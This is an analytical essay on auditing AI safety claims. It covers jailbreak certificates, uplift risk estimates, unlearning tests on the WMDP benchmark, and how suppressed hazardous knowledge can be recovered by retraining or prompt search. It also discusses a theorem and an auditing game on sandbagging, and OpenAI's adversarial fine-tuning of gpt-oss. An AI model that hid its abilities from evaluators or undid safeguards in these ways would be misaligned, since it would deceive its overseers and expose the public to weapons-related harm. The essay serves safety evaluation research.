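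One successful attack refutes the claim that "no way round the safeguards exists", but no number of failed attacks proves it, because the claim is universal and its opposite ("some way round exists") is existential. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues work out how many trials it takes to establish each kind of claim about a network's inner workings. An experiment can certify a claim only if it can distinguish the real system from the most similar system for which the claim is false. They measure this difference by *D*\*, the average information each trial provides. At 95% confidence, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim needs at least about 3/*D*\* trials on average.

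The existential test checked whether some single change inside a model would suppress refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests. For each of the five models that normally refused most such requests, 120 to 200 live trials were enough to certify that such a change exists. With the change in place, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. This refutes any claim that these models keep refusing when an attacker can alter their internals.

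Universal claims take more trials to prove because the evidence has to rule out every candidate. He and colleagues also asked how few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, could carry out a given task. Showing that no single head was enough took about 1,000 trials per model. Showing that no pair was enough took between 100,000 and 300,000, since the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. They could prove these claims because they could list every head and every pair.

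A hypothetical twin of Model R might behave identically except that it often complies with one particular phrasing. A trial can distinguish the two only if it uses that phrasing, and there are too many possible phrasings to list, so each trial provides almost no information on average. On this reasoning, no realistic number of refusals can certify that Model R refuses every input. An auditor must either make a narrower claim or know something about how attacks behave.

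### Certificates against jailbreaks

Some researchers have tried to provide that knowledge as a mathematical guarantee. The best-known early attempt, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), defends against jailbreaks that append a string of computer-chosen characters to a harmful request. Small changes can break these strings. In tests on two models, randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

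SmoothLLM exploits this by making *N* copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changing a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers all the copies, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. The system then returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority. If *s* is the probability that a single altered copy is safe, the attack fails with the probability that at least half of the copies are safe:

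Σ (from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*) C(*N*, *t*) × *s*^*t* × (1 − *s*)^(*N* − *t*)

To calculate *s*, Robey and colleagues assume that the added string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* of the string's characters change and works otherwise. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Under this assumption, *s* is the probability that the random alterations change at least *k* of the string's characters.

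Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once *k* or more of its characters are changed. They found that it rarely holds on two seven-billion-parameter models, where the attack success rate fell gradually with more changes and did not reach zero. Their version allows altered copies to remain harmful with a probability of up to ε after *k* or more changes. In their worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05 and wants 95% protection. The measured curve for one attack on Llama 2 gives *k* = 6, and ten copies are enough.

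The example prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The chance that at least six of these changes fall in the added string is about 98%, so *s* is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or roughly 93%. A majority vote over ten copies then raises the protection above 99.9%.

However, ε is defined for a single string, while the organisation estimates it by averaging over many attack prompts. If the 5% average comes from one string in 20 that survives almost any alteration, all ten copies of that string will be harmful and voting will not help. The calculated protection would then be far too high for the strings an attacker would keep. The average is safe to use only if the strings are about equally fragile.

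Other attacks fall outside both guarantees. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who cannot adapt the string to the random alterations as the defence makes them, and they leave changes of meaning, as opposed to characters, to future work. Neither certificate covers an attacker who spreads a request over several turns of conversation. A persuasive request in ordinary language may also stay readable after a few characters are altered, and then the defence has no brittle string to break. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested an attack that rewrites the request, and the defence had to alter more characters to give the same protection. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without the defence.

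*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent certificate, which guarantees robustness to every variant of an input within a calculated number of edits. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The guarantee is a universal claim, but finite evidence can support it because the set of variants is bounded. It doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the whole request, as human red-teamers routinely do.

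### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer who cannot prove that nobody will evade its safeguards may still be able to argue that few people will, and that the resulting harm is small. Clymer and colleagues make this argument for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, is too dangerous for the developer to claim that it is incapable of serious harm. Red-teamers try to fulfil a set of harmful requests in any order, and the developer plots how many each person fulfils against the time they spend evading the safeguards. Because constant bans would interrupt the work, the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to their scores for each ban a real user would have faced. The result is *E*(*r*), the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

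An "uplift model" converts this into an annual risk of *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and subtracts the risk with no model. (The printed formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve of the unprotected model, apparently by mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for attackers without AI.) Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests to the unprotected model, and safeguards increase this to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

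In a hypothetical example, ten attackers a year each give up after 100 days. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of success. With the unprotected model, the chance is 5% after 100 days and 2% after 60. If evading the safeguards takes up a total of 40 of the 100 days, each attacker has only 60 days for the work itself, so the chance is 2%. Expected successes are then 0.2 a year, compared with 0.5 with the unprotected model and 0.1 without AI. The safeguards have cut the uplift from 0.4 successes a year to 0.1.

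The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes this continually updated estimate as one of several ways to link test results to deployment decisions.

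The result depends heavily on *E*(*r*), which is hard to measure for the people the safeguards are meant to stop. In the invented example, the safeguards delay a novice by 40 days. In the Institute's comparison, an expert needed just over seven hours, about one working day, to jailbreak the best-defended system. A novice who could match this and reuse the jailbreak for the rest of the project would lose only one day in 100, and the safeguards would barely reduce the risk. In the model, safeguards have a large effect only if novices are much slower than experts, or if bans and repairs keep forcing novices to start again. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer retrains the safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, which would help if the developer finds the jailbreaks that attackers are using.

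The same problem affects the one-month deadline, which starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. In the simulation, the risk reaches the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice it. An attacker who shares a jailbreak only with friends might keep it secret for longer than that.

The remaining numbers come largely from surveys of specialists, who estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. Risk is proportional to *a* and to *D*, so a tenfold error in either estimate produces a tenfold error in the result. "Expert assessment" is also the only evidence offered for several of the supporting claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the model's assumptions are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters,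 and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. They also warn that too much caution could burden companies with false alarms.

I think the exercise is still worthwhile, because a reviewer who distrusts the conclusion can dispute a particular number and see how much the risk changes. It works best for harms that take an attacker weeks of repeated help. If a few answers are enough to cause serious damage, it may happen before the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

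## Can a model that fails a knowledge test still hold the knowledge?

No single answer can show that Model F lacks the hazardous knowledge, so auditors ask many questions and count the correct answers. If the model does no better than guessing, its developer can offer the score as evidence that the knowledge is absent. A model trained on filtered data would fail such a test because it never learned the material. A model that has gone through unlearning may fail because it no longer retrieves the knowledge when asked, even though its weights still hold it.

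### A test with four options

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about that knowledge itself would help attackers. The team withheld 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for more sensitive ones.

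The tester usually takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without asking it to write anything. A model that guesses scores 25% on average. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the open model Zephyr-7B, which scored 65.5% in biology, knew the answers to about 54% of the questions. Scores also vary by luck. On the 1,273 biology questions that *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used, a model that guessed every answer would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts.

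Li and colleagues write that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into the steps of an attack. Low scores need similar caution, because the test measures whether a model can recognise a fact among four options, whereas an attacker would want explanations, procedures in the right order and advice when something goes wrong. Some laboratory knowledge is also tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Li and colleagues say the biology questions touch on some of this, such as troubleshooting experiments, but a multiple-choice answer cannot show whether a model could guide a novice through a failed experiment.

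The scoring can also hide a malfunction. The tester takes the most probable of four letters, so even a model that would produce gibberish if it had to write a sentence gives an answer. An auditor should expect a score of 25% both from a model that never learned the subject and from one that breaks down whenever the subject comes up.

### How representation misdirection works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a leading unlearning method introduced alongside WMDP, can make a model break down in this way. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. These numbers represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text and is designed to leave activations for other text unchanged.

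The developer needs a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of harmless text. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and for the retain set they used Wikipedia articles. Training then adjusts the weights with two aims:

- For text from the forget set, the activations at one chosen layer should move towards *c* × *u*, where *u* is a random direction that the developer picks once at the start and *c* sets how far the activations move.
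- For text from the retain set, the activations at that layer should stay close to those of the original model.

Written as a quantity for the training to minimise, with *h* for the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ for those of the original, this is:

average of ‖*h*(forget text) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × average of ‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

The number α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving harmless abilities. Li and colleagues also describe a variant called CUT, which gets its direction by comparing prompts that address the model as a novice with prompts that address it as an expert. Later researchers generally use the random direction instead.

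CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The biology score is still slightly higher than luck would explain. Corrected for guessing, it implies that the model knew about 6% of the answers, unless it found some of them by eliminating implausible options.

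Li and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the knowledge was no longer recoverable. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the model's activations, on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original 34-billion-parameter model, but had still not succeeded on the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

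Both results are also compatible with a model that still holds the knowledge. The training changes the weights of only three layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the disturbance as unstructured, and the procedure does not locate the weights that store particular facts. The later layers still contain whatever they contributed to answering a biology question, but they now receive noise instead of a usable representation of the question.

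Knowledge is *suppressed* when the weights still hold it but the model's ordinary processing does not reach it, and *removed* when the weights no longer hold it. A claim that the knowledge is absent requires removal. If the knowledge is only suppressed, the attacker's cost with the model, *C*₁, is at most the cost of undoing the suppression, which may be far below the cost of getting the knowledge elsewhere. An auditor can sometimes prove suppression by making a change to the model that supplies none of the missing information. If the answers return, the weights must already have held that information. If they don't, this doesn't prove removal, because the auditor may have tried the wrong change.

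### Five texts about cybersecurity

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, made this kind of change to close variants of RMU. Their main variant adds a fixed vector to a model's original activations, whereas RMU replaces those activations. They used a random vector to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, then tried to recover the knowledge with full access to the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

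| What the researchers did | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the original model | 63.9 | 43.3 | 58.4 |
| Tested the unlearned model | 26.8 | 25.3 | 55.9 |
| Read answers from the last layer's activations | 26.8 | 25.1 | Not tested |
| Added a prompt found by automated search | 30.1 | 25.4 | 56.1 |
| Trained the model on five biology texts | 59.0 | 33.6 | 57.5 |
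| Trained the model on five cybersecurity texts | 58.1 | 42.3 | 58.2 |
| Changed the weights in two other ways | 57.2 and 62.8 | 38.7 and 41.2 | 56.5 and 57.4 |

The most informative result came from training on five cybersecurity texts, which restored about 84% of the biology score that unlearning had removed. Five texts about computer security can hardly teach a model biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. The likely explanation is that both subjects had been unlearned with the same vector, so reversing its effect on one also reversed its effect on the other. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, so the recovery was not a general effect of further training.

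A few general biology papers were also enough, so an attacker would not need any hazardous text, which makes *C*₁ much lower. A company that offered fine-tuning of this model and screened uploads only for dangerous biology would also have let the cybersecurity texts through.

These results explain why the linear probes were misleading. A probe can detect when a model computes the answer internally but doesn't output it. After RMU, the model probably doesn't compute the answer at all, because the disturbance comes early in the network, so a probe finds little in the activations. Activations show an auditor only what the model computes on a given question, and the weights may hold knowledge that this computation no longer uses.

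Dang and colleagues also tried vectors that represent a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. After training on five biology texts, the truthfulness variant scored 25.3% in biology, so an auditor who stopped there would have found no sign of the knowledge. One of the other changes to the weights raised the same variant's score to 62.8%. The choice of vector also affects how the model behaves when it fails. With a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of the harmless instructions in one test, up from 3.8% before unlearning, while its WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%. An unlearned model's refusal may therefore reflect the developer's choice of vector, and is weak evidence of what the model still knows.

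The recovery tests covered only Dang and colleagues' own variants of RMU in a seven-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently. One of the changes to the weights also relied on a comparison with the original model, which a thief with only the unlearned weights could not make and an attacker with the original would have no reason to make. But a developer could give an auditor both models, and training on the five texts required only the unlearned one. Dang and colleagues accept that their variants may amount to "superficial masking" of the knowledge.

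### Searching for the right prompt

Attackers who use a chat service cannot change the weights, so suppression may still be a useful safeguard against them. In the table above, a prompt found by search raised the biology score by only about three points. The same kind of search raised the refusal variant's score from 26.2% to 41.4%, so the protection depends on details of the unlearning.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, searched more widely by using one language model to write variations of a question and keeping those that brought the unlearned model closest to the correct answer. The search ran for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. They tested it with 100 WMDP biology questions on versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had produced using six unlearning methods. For comparison, they sampled up to 1,000 answers without refining the prompt. The table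 gives the percentage of questions for which each approach obtained the correct answer.

| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL (trains the model to say that it does not know) | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL (trains the model on an edited version of its own predictions) | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| IDKDPO (trains the model to prefer saying that it does not know) | 28 | 58 | 69 |
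| NPO (makes the original answers less likely) | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff (trains against the forget set and for the retain set) | 21 | 24 | 31 |

Random guessing on 100 questions would usually score between 17% and 33%, so all six models appear to lack the knowledge when asked plainly. Under the search, four of them answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. The search easily overcame the two methods that teach a model to say "I don't know", as one would expect if those methods mostly teach a new reply and leave the knowledge in place.

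These percentages overstate what the models knew, though it is hard to tell by how much. The search was given the correct answer as its target and made thousands of attempts to reach it. A model that picked a letter at random on each attempt would hit the correct one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). The models in the experiment clearly did not pick independently each time, since SimNPO stayed at 22% through 100 samples. But a prompt may push a model from one letter to another without drawing on any biology. To measure this effect, the researchers would have to run the same search on a comparable model that never learned the material, and their main results include no such control.

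Luck is a weaker explanation for the results on TOFU, a test in which models unlearn facts about fictitious authors and must answer in their own words. A one-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU gave the answer to 0.25% of questions when asked plainly and 16.5% under the prompt search. For SimNPO, the figures were 2% and 60%. The model that wrote the prompts knew the answers and might have hinted at them, so a control would still be useful.

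Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO scored almost the same on plain WMDP questions, but the search succeeded nearly twice as often against NPO. On TOFU, it succeeded more often against SimNPO. This suggests that an auditor cannot use the standard score to predict which of two unlearned models will withstand a determined user.

### Asking the same question 64 times

An ordinary user may not need special prompts either. Standard unlearning tests use greedy decoding, so they show only one of a model's possible answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead sampled repeatedly, as chat services usually do. They define their measure as

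leak@*k* = expected value of max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)

where each *S* is a score from 0 to 1 for how much one of *k* sampled answers reveals. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers gives the knowledge away. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, leakage rose sharply with *k* under almost all settings. In an example they examine, the first few words of an answer account for much of the effect: once the model happens to produce the start of the forgotten answer, the rest follows with high confidence.

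Their examples also show how this measure can mislead. Three unlearned models were meant to forget a news story in which a Polish bus route changed its number from 666 to 669. All three gave irrelevant text with greedy decoding, but gave 669 within 64 samples. A model retrained without the story also gave 669 within 64 samples, presumably because it is a natural guess for anyone who knows the old number.

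Repeated sampling gives better evidence when the auditor also tests a control. Suppose an unlearned model gives a correct answer in 5% of samples and a control does so in 0.5%. Over 64 samples, the unlearned model has about a 96% chance of giving the answer at least once, but the control has a 27% chance too. An auditor who looked only at whether the answer ever appeared would often wrongly conclude that the control had hidden knowledge. The tenfold difference in the rate per sample is the better evidence. For hazardous biology, the ideal control would be a counterpart of the unlearned model built like Model F. Few developers will have trained one, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could serve for models of similar size.

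### What a convincing test would include

An auditor who questions a model to test the claim that it lacks hazardous knowledge should start with free-form questions, because a multiple-choice score near 25% has too many possible explanations. The questions should ask for procedures and troubleshooting as well as facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a language model to grade free-form answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 3, which makes it practical to grade thousands of them. For the most sensitive subjects, specialists would need to check a sample of the grades, since the grading model can mistake a confident wrong answer for a useful one.

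The auditor should then ask the same questions with several prompting methods, including an automated search, and sample many answers to each, because an unlearned model can resist one method but reveal the knowledge under another. The control should get the same procedure and number of attempts, so that the auditor can subtract whatever guessing and leading questions produce.

Inspecting a model's activations can also reveal answers that the model works out but does not state. The inspection has to cover every layer, because when Dang and colleagues tried a second variant, which deletes part of the activations and adds nothing, they could recover more of the answers from the middle layers than from the last one. As with token probabilities, an outside auditor would usually need the developer's cooperation to inspect activations.

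A clean result on all of these tests would make it unlikely that an ordinary user could get the knowledge by asking. It would not show that the knowledge is gone, because these tests all leave the model's weights unchanged. Dang and colleagues' random-vector model appeared to lack the knowledge, both on multiple-choice questions and in the activations of every layer, and a prompt found by search barely improved its score. But further training on five texts restored most of its biology knowledge. An auditor who wants to distinguish suppression from removal therefore has to change the weights too, and even then the result depends on which changes the auditor tries.

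A developer can also train a model to pass the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method that repeatedly samples the model during training, finds the answers that leak most, and adds them to the forget set. On the TOFU benchmark, leakage stayed almost at zero even over 128 samples. The method may remove knowledge more thoroughly than earlier methods, or it may suppress it more thoroughly. Repeated sampling can't show which, because the model was trained to pass that test. Auditors would do better to keep some of their methods and questions private.

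The choice of questions leaves another gap. Li and colleagues drew the biology forget set from the papers behind the WMDP questions, so the unlearned models were trained to forget the test's own sources. The private questions are reassuring, but they came from the same effort, and a model might retain hazardous knowledge from papers that neither the forget set nor the test covers. It might also keep fragments that are too incomplete to produce correct answers but still save an attacker time. A claim that hazardous knowledge is absent depends on how much time the model could save an attacker, which the share of correct answers doesn't measure.

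## Can any test show the most that a model could do?

A regulator who relies on a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge needs to know the most an attacker could get out of the model, but a test shows only how much one tester got out of it. The two amounts can differ widely, as they did for the unlearned models that scored no better than guessing until researchers retrained them. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability an evaluator measured and the ability someone else could bring out with better tools, more computing power or further training.

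### Why a capability score is a lower bound

An evaluator can try only some of the attempts open to an attacker, so failed attacks cannot prove a refusal claim. For the same reason, the best score an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the best score an attacker with the same resources could reach. Further attempts can raise the reported score but never lower it.

Much of the capability an attacker can add comes from outside the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine security flaws in a small program and had a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) look for them. With conventional code-scanning tools and hand-written test inputs around the model, the system found all nine. Without them, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line of code for only two. The researchers had refined the tools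 against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would do on other programs. But the effect is not confined to tiny models. They cite a study in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the software around it.

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the test is sound. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' scoring code read the answers from comments in the test program and reported a perfect result. In a separate experiment, an automated judge counted 40% of the attacks on one model as successes, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. An auditor should therefore check for leaked answers and lenient grading before treating a high score as a lower bound.

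### Mahran's one-sided bound

The usual remedy for the elicitation gap is more effort, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that no amount of questioning can make a score an upper limit on a model's ability if the model may be holding back. The argument is about which inputs an agent, whether a model or a person, can tell apart.

Write *s* ≡_A *s*′ when evaluator *A* cannot tell input *s* from input *s*′. Examinee *B* is at least as discerning as *A* if *s* ≡_B *s*′ always implies *s* ≡_A *s*′, so that *B* never confuses two inputs that *A* can separate. Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so the 20 solutions look to it like ten. It sends a solution to the examinee and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent.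 The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent's reply depends on an input only through what the agent perceives, so inputs that look identical to it get the same reply.
2. An examinee that reads both the answer and the reasoning can work out which of the evaluator's ten groups a solution belongs to.
3. It can then ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as an examinee that reads only final answers would. The evaluator sees the same replies from both.
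4. An examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to give the same reply to two solutions that the evaluator can separate. That reply cannot match both, so the examinee fails at least one of them.

A pass therefore shows that the examinee draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it sets no upper limit on how many more the examinee draws.

Adding a second evaluator who reads the reasoning helps only if the examinee cooperates. A cooperative examinee can now show that it reads the reasoning too, which raises the minimum ability the test can establish. An examinee that wants to hide this ability can keep replying as before, failing on every flawed solution just as one that really ignored the reasoning would. Mahran proves more generally that if *B* is at least as discerning as some weaker agent *C*, then *B* can reproduce *C*'s behaviour exactly, and no evaluator who sees only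 behaviour, however discerning, can tell them apart.

This result assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, with no memory from one question to the next. To be sure of the floor, the evaluator must test both members of every pair that the examinee might confuse, which Mahran accepts is infeasible. If replies are partly random, an examinee that confuses a pair can still pass on both members by luck. The probability of this is at most 1/4, and it falls to at most 4^(−*m*) when the evaluator asks about each member *m* times. The theorem shows only that suitable replies exist. To produce them, a real model would have to know how the weaker one behaves and be able to imitate it. If it did so badly, a sharper evaluator could notice the difference, though an odd pattern of mistakes does not prove that anyone is hiding anything.

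A model can also tell inputs apart without knowing the answers. Mahran points out that a model that can copy its prompt distinguishes every input, whatever it understands. Model F, the hypothetical model trained without the hazardous documents, could easily tell two virology questions apart and answer neither. The floor is therefore of little use for hazardous knowledge. The important part of the theorem is that a model that knows the material could answer like one that doesn't. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperates.

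For Model F, that assumption is mild as long as the auditor believes the developer's account of the training. To hide an ability, a model has to recognise when to hide it and respond with a worse answer, and deleting documents doesn't teach it to do either. If Model F fails a question, it probably either lacks the knowledge or was asked badly, and the auditor can make the second explanation less likely with more effort. The assumption is much stronger if the developer also trained Model F to give poor answers on the topic, or has a reason to fake the result. The auditor can't settle that by asking more questions. Changing the weights may help, because the theorem applies only to a model whose weights stay fixed.

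### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden trigger. A blue team of similar size had to identify those models without knowing how the red team had trained them. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one task, which proved that it still had the hidden ability.

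| Model | What the red team built | Sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on most tasks | Yes |
| Oak | A 70-billion-parameter model that underperformed only on hacking exercises, and also overused double negatives | Yes |
| Baobab | A model that overused double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options | No |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switched languages while reasoning | No |
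| Yew | The same 8-billion-parameter model that Cedar imitated, padded to look larger | No |

The odd habits were meant to cause false alarms. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% for a win.

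In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and dropped its accusation against Maple, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two out of five. It ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking exercises. The table includes what the researchers learned when they examined the methods again after the game.

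| Method | Effect on the sandbagging models | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and weak signs in Oak | Many false alarms, even for Yew |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Oak's score on hacking by 8 points, but Cedar's less than some honest models' | Raised scores unpredictably, even with irrelevant prompts |
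| Probing activations for deception | Pointed to Cedar on many tasks but failed on Oak | Fired on Baobab's double negatives |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Fully restored both | Sometimes raised scores by about 10 points, and by far more on tic-tac-toe |
| Training on an example of a different task | Restored Cedar on most tasks but not Oak | Also raised a reference model's score by 10 points |
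| Training the model to stop refusing | No improvement | No improvement |

Training on a single example was the best method by a wide margin. After the game, the researchers found that it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, probably enough to expose Oak. The false alarms were harder to avoid. The clearest case is Yew, an unchanged copy of a model the blue team already had as a trusted reference. The team expected a larger model to do better and treated Yew's ordinary weakness as suspicious.

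Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train on examples of the tested task as a precaution. This suits an auditor who wants to know the most a model can do. If an honest model's score rises by ten points after one example, it also had more ability than the first test found, so the auditor can record the higher score without deciding whether anyone meant to hide it. However, training on an example can also teach the model something new. The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example.

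The game used one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, so it cannot give a detection rate. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model. Models that resist further training may also be harder to unlock than these were. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to withhold answers even under persistent prompting and, to some extent, after further training.

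### When the developer hides the knowledge

The red team trained the models directly to underperform, which Taylor and colleagues describe as representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Transcripts and prompts would therefore fail at least as badly against a developer who trains a knowledgeable model to answer like an ignorant one. A developer could also do this by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow unlearning, meant to remove a dangerous ability, may only make the model underperform.

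Training on correct examples should also work for hazardous knowledge, but the auditor would have to adapt it. Someone with the relevant expertise has to write the example, and the auditor has to hold and protect it. The auditor also has to test the model on questions the example doesn't answer; otherwise a correct reply might come from the example and not from knowledge already in the weights. Cedar was mostly hiding reasoning and coding skill, which a model can show on any new problem. Facts about a pathogen are more specific, so recovering some of them is weaker evidence about the rest.

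Methods that look for signs of intent are poorly suited to finding knowledge that a developer has suppressed. If a model reasons about whether to underperform, its written reasoning may reveal this, and a probe may detect deception. But a model with suppressed knowledge can give a wrong answer without planning to, and may have nothing resembling an intention to deceive.

The game also doesn't show how often these methods would wrongly flag a model like F. Its rules barred honest models from scoring more than five points below the models they came from, because the researchers could not reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. A filtered model scores lower on its missing subject by design, so it could not have taken part as an honest model. An auditor who relied on the game's methods would have no tested way to clear it.

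### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Since no test shows the most a model could do, the practical substitute is to try harder than the expected attacker and then leave room for error. If the testers' best score is *M* and a model becomes dangerous at score *T*, the developer releases the model only if *M* + *m* < *T*, where the safety margin *m* allows for attempts nobody made. Choosing *m* takes judgement because nobody has measured how much those attempts would raise the score.

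The fullest public attempt at this is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that NBC News jailbroke. Because an open release is permanent, OpenAI's researchers attacked the model themselves before releasing it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. They first trained a version to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without harming the model's general ability. Starting from that version, they trained one model to do as well as possible on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

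They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from other developers. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On other biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Retraining barely helped in cybersecurity. The retrained model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

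The researchers also looked for signs that they had stopped too early. Letting many copies of the model vote on each biology question did not improve the results, and neither supervised training nor other ways of using more computing power added more than four points in cybersecurity. These findings make it less likely that a small extra effort of the same kind would have changed the results, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of effort.

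OpenAI compared the model against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so a retrained model that was mostly weaker than o3 should be below it too. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field. The study also found that the model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

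### How wide was the margin?

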